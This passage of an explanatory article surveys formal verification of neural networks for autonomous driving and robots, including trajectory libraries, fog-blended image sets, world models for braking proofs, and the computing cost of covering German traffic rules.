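A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs. This is easy for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can define a dangerous encounter by setting a range for each input. They could do the same for a planner that receives a list of vehicle positions and speeds.

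The German traffic-light rule R-IN2 refers to a light, a stop line and a lane, but an end-to-end network receives pixels. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, and no known formula picks out exactly those lists that show a red light for the car's lane. A program that did so would itself be a perception system, and its mistakes would become part of the definition of a red-light input. Many current networks also take in lidar data, maps or route instructions, as Guan and colleagues describe, so the definition would have to cover all combinations of these inputs as well.

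Researchers often use a set that is easy to define instead, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. One group in the 2025 competition chose three photographs of German traffic signs for each of its networks and asked whether the network would still recognise the sign after such changes. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers only slightly altered copies of that photograph, so it does not show that the network will recognise other stop signs on the road. Enlarging the set does not help much because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set large enough to include a night-time version of a photograph also contains images that no camera could take.

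Another approach is to assume, as the collision verifiers do, that perception errors stay within bounds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls such assumptions perception contracts. The proof then depends on the contract but no longer has to cover pixel inputs.

### Verifying the controller instead of the planner

Nath and colleagues leave the large planner unverified. They verify a small neural network that steers a robot along a trajectory the planner has already produced. It has at most 100 neurons and receives only the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the trajectory. Because the trajectory is fixed, the planner doesn't appear in the calculation at all. Before the robot sets off, they build a library:

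1. They sample a trajectory from the planner and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. They compute every state the robot could reach while following it, for all starting states in a given set and all disturbances up to a given size.
3. They add the trajectory to the library if all these states avoid the obstacles and the final ones lie in the goal area.

During operation, the planner proposes a new trajectory, but the robot follows the most similar one in the library. A larger library keeps the robot closer to the planner's proposal. If one sample in ten resembles the proposed trajectory, 30 samples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including a similar one, provided all the samples pass the check.

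| Robot | Planner | Time to compute the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground robot | Neural ODE | 101 s |
| Simulated quadcopter in two dimensions | Diffusion, flow matching and neural ODE | 123 s on average |
| Simulated quadcopter in three dimensions | Diffusion | 2,153 s |

For the three-dimensional quadcopter, the verified network had only 16 hidden neurons, and the calculation took 36 minutes for a five-second flight. Nath and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot on two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the route from a photograph and a written instruction, and the robot stayed inside the computed set.

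For the two-dimensional quadcopter, 78.5 per cent of the diffusion planner's trajectories were safe when the robot carried them out without correction, and 94.4 per cent were safe when the small network corrected deviations. Only the verified trajectories were safe for every starting state in the set. The difference was larger for the language model's routes on the ground robot, where 16 per cent of 50 attempts were safe without the library.

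The proof covers the small network, the stored trajectories and a model of the robot with limited disturbances. It does not show that the planner proposes safe trajectories. The obstacles in these tests stood still, whereas a car would need a library for moving traffic, which differs at every junction. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, have since made the calculation fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving. They tested it on pushing objects and flying a quadrotor, not on driving.

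### Fog that nobody drove through

Ghalan and colleagues verified the driving network itself. They trained four networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car using a front camera. They trained two for a motorway and two for an urban road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. A separate controller kept the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h).

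To define the set of images, they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = clear image + s · (foggy image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier therefore has only one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 parts and calculates how far the steering could differ from the network's steering in clear conditions. Because only s varies and the network runs once per image, the method works for networks far larger than those Nath and colleagues could verify.

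The car has 67 centimetres of room on each side of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that an average steering error of 0.84 degrees would bring it to the lane's edge in 1.85 seconds. They accepted a network if its average error along the route stayed below this limit for every combination of strengths, and compared the results with test drives.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
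|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear only | In lane, accepted | Left lane, rejected | Left lane, rejected |
| Motorway, all conditions | In lane, accepted | In lane, accepted | In lane, accepted |
| Urban road, clear only | Left lane, rejected | Left lane, rejected | Left lane, rejected |
| Urban road, all conditions | In lane, rejected | In lane, rejected | In lane, accepted |

The verifier's verdict matched the outcome of the drive in 10 of 12 cases, and it accepted no network that left its lane. The two mismatches arose because the verifier allows the fog's strength to differ at each of the 133 checked points. The researchers found fog patterns of this kind that push the average error over the limit, although they would rarely occur in a real drive.

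The researchers chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when the car left its lane on the motorway, so the agreement there is partly built in. The urban road is the fairer test. On that road, the network accepted for low sun drifted up to 67 centimetres from the lane centre, which is all the room it had.

The proof concerns the average steering error, and a small average doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A car that steers too far left on half of the route and too far right on the other half has an average error near zero. In full fog on the urban road, the clear-trained network's average error was only 69 per cent of the limit, but the car left the lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the error just exceeds the limit in images blended at 41 per cent fog strength. But the test laps took place in full fog, so the average evidently missed whatever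 went wrong. The blended images also only approximate thinner fog, and the proof includes no other road users.

### Replacing the camera with a model

Verifying closed-loop driving from images also requires a model of what the camera will see after each command. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate the camera image for any given distance and speed, with a few additional inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. The verifier can then treat the image network, the perception network, the brake controller and the car's motion as one system.

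Their test case is a simulated car that uses images of 32 by 32 pixels and must stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided all combinations of distance up to 60 metres and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car always stops in time.

| Images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
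| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

Many of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller, because the simulated car's maximum deceleration of about 7.9 m/s² is too low to stop it in time from roughly 32 per cent of the grid. The greyscale results use the image generator from the earlier work, and the colour results use the new image network. Almost all of the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had yet to analyse. They estimate that verifying the whole colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours, including the 550 already used, if it follows the same pattern as the greyscale one.

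The type of perception network also affects how much can be verified. Within ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with a conventional image network but only 10 with the original benchmark's larger, attention-based network, which estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a simpler image model that generates exactly one image for each state. This makes the proof easier but leaves out changes in weather and light. With either model, the proof applies to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and they trained it only on simulated images.

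### The distance to a traffic rule

None of these proofs covers a complete traffic rule. The braking proof comes closest to closed-loop driving, but it involves one car, one stationary obstacle and no traffic signs. To prove that an end-to-end network obeys the German stop-sign rule, researchers would need an image model that can generate every kind of stop sign and junction. They would also have to track whether the car has already stopped for three seconds.

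Including other road users would greatly increase the computing time. The greyscale proof used two variables, distance and speed, and took about a tenth of a GPU-hour per cell. Adding one moving car with its own position and speed, each divided into 100 steps, would turn 10,000 cells into 100 million. At the same rate, the proof would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or more than 1,100 years on one GPU. A better choice of cells would reduce this considerably, but the priority rules R-IN3 to R-IN5 all involve at least one other moving vehicle, and a busy junction has many.
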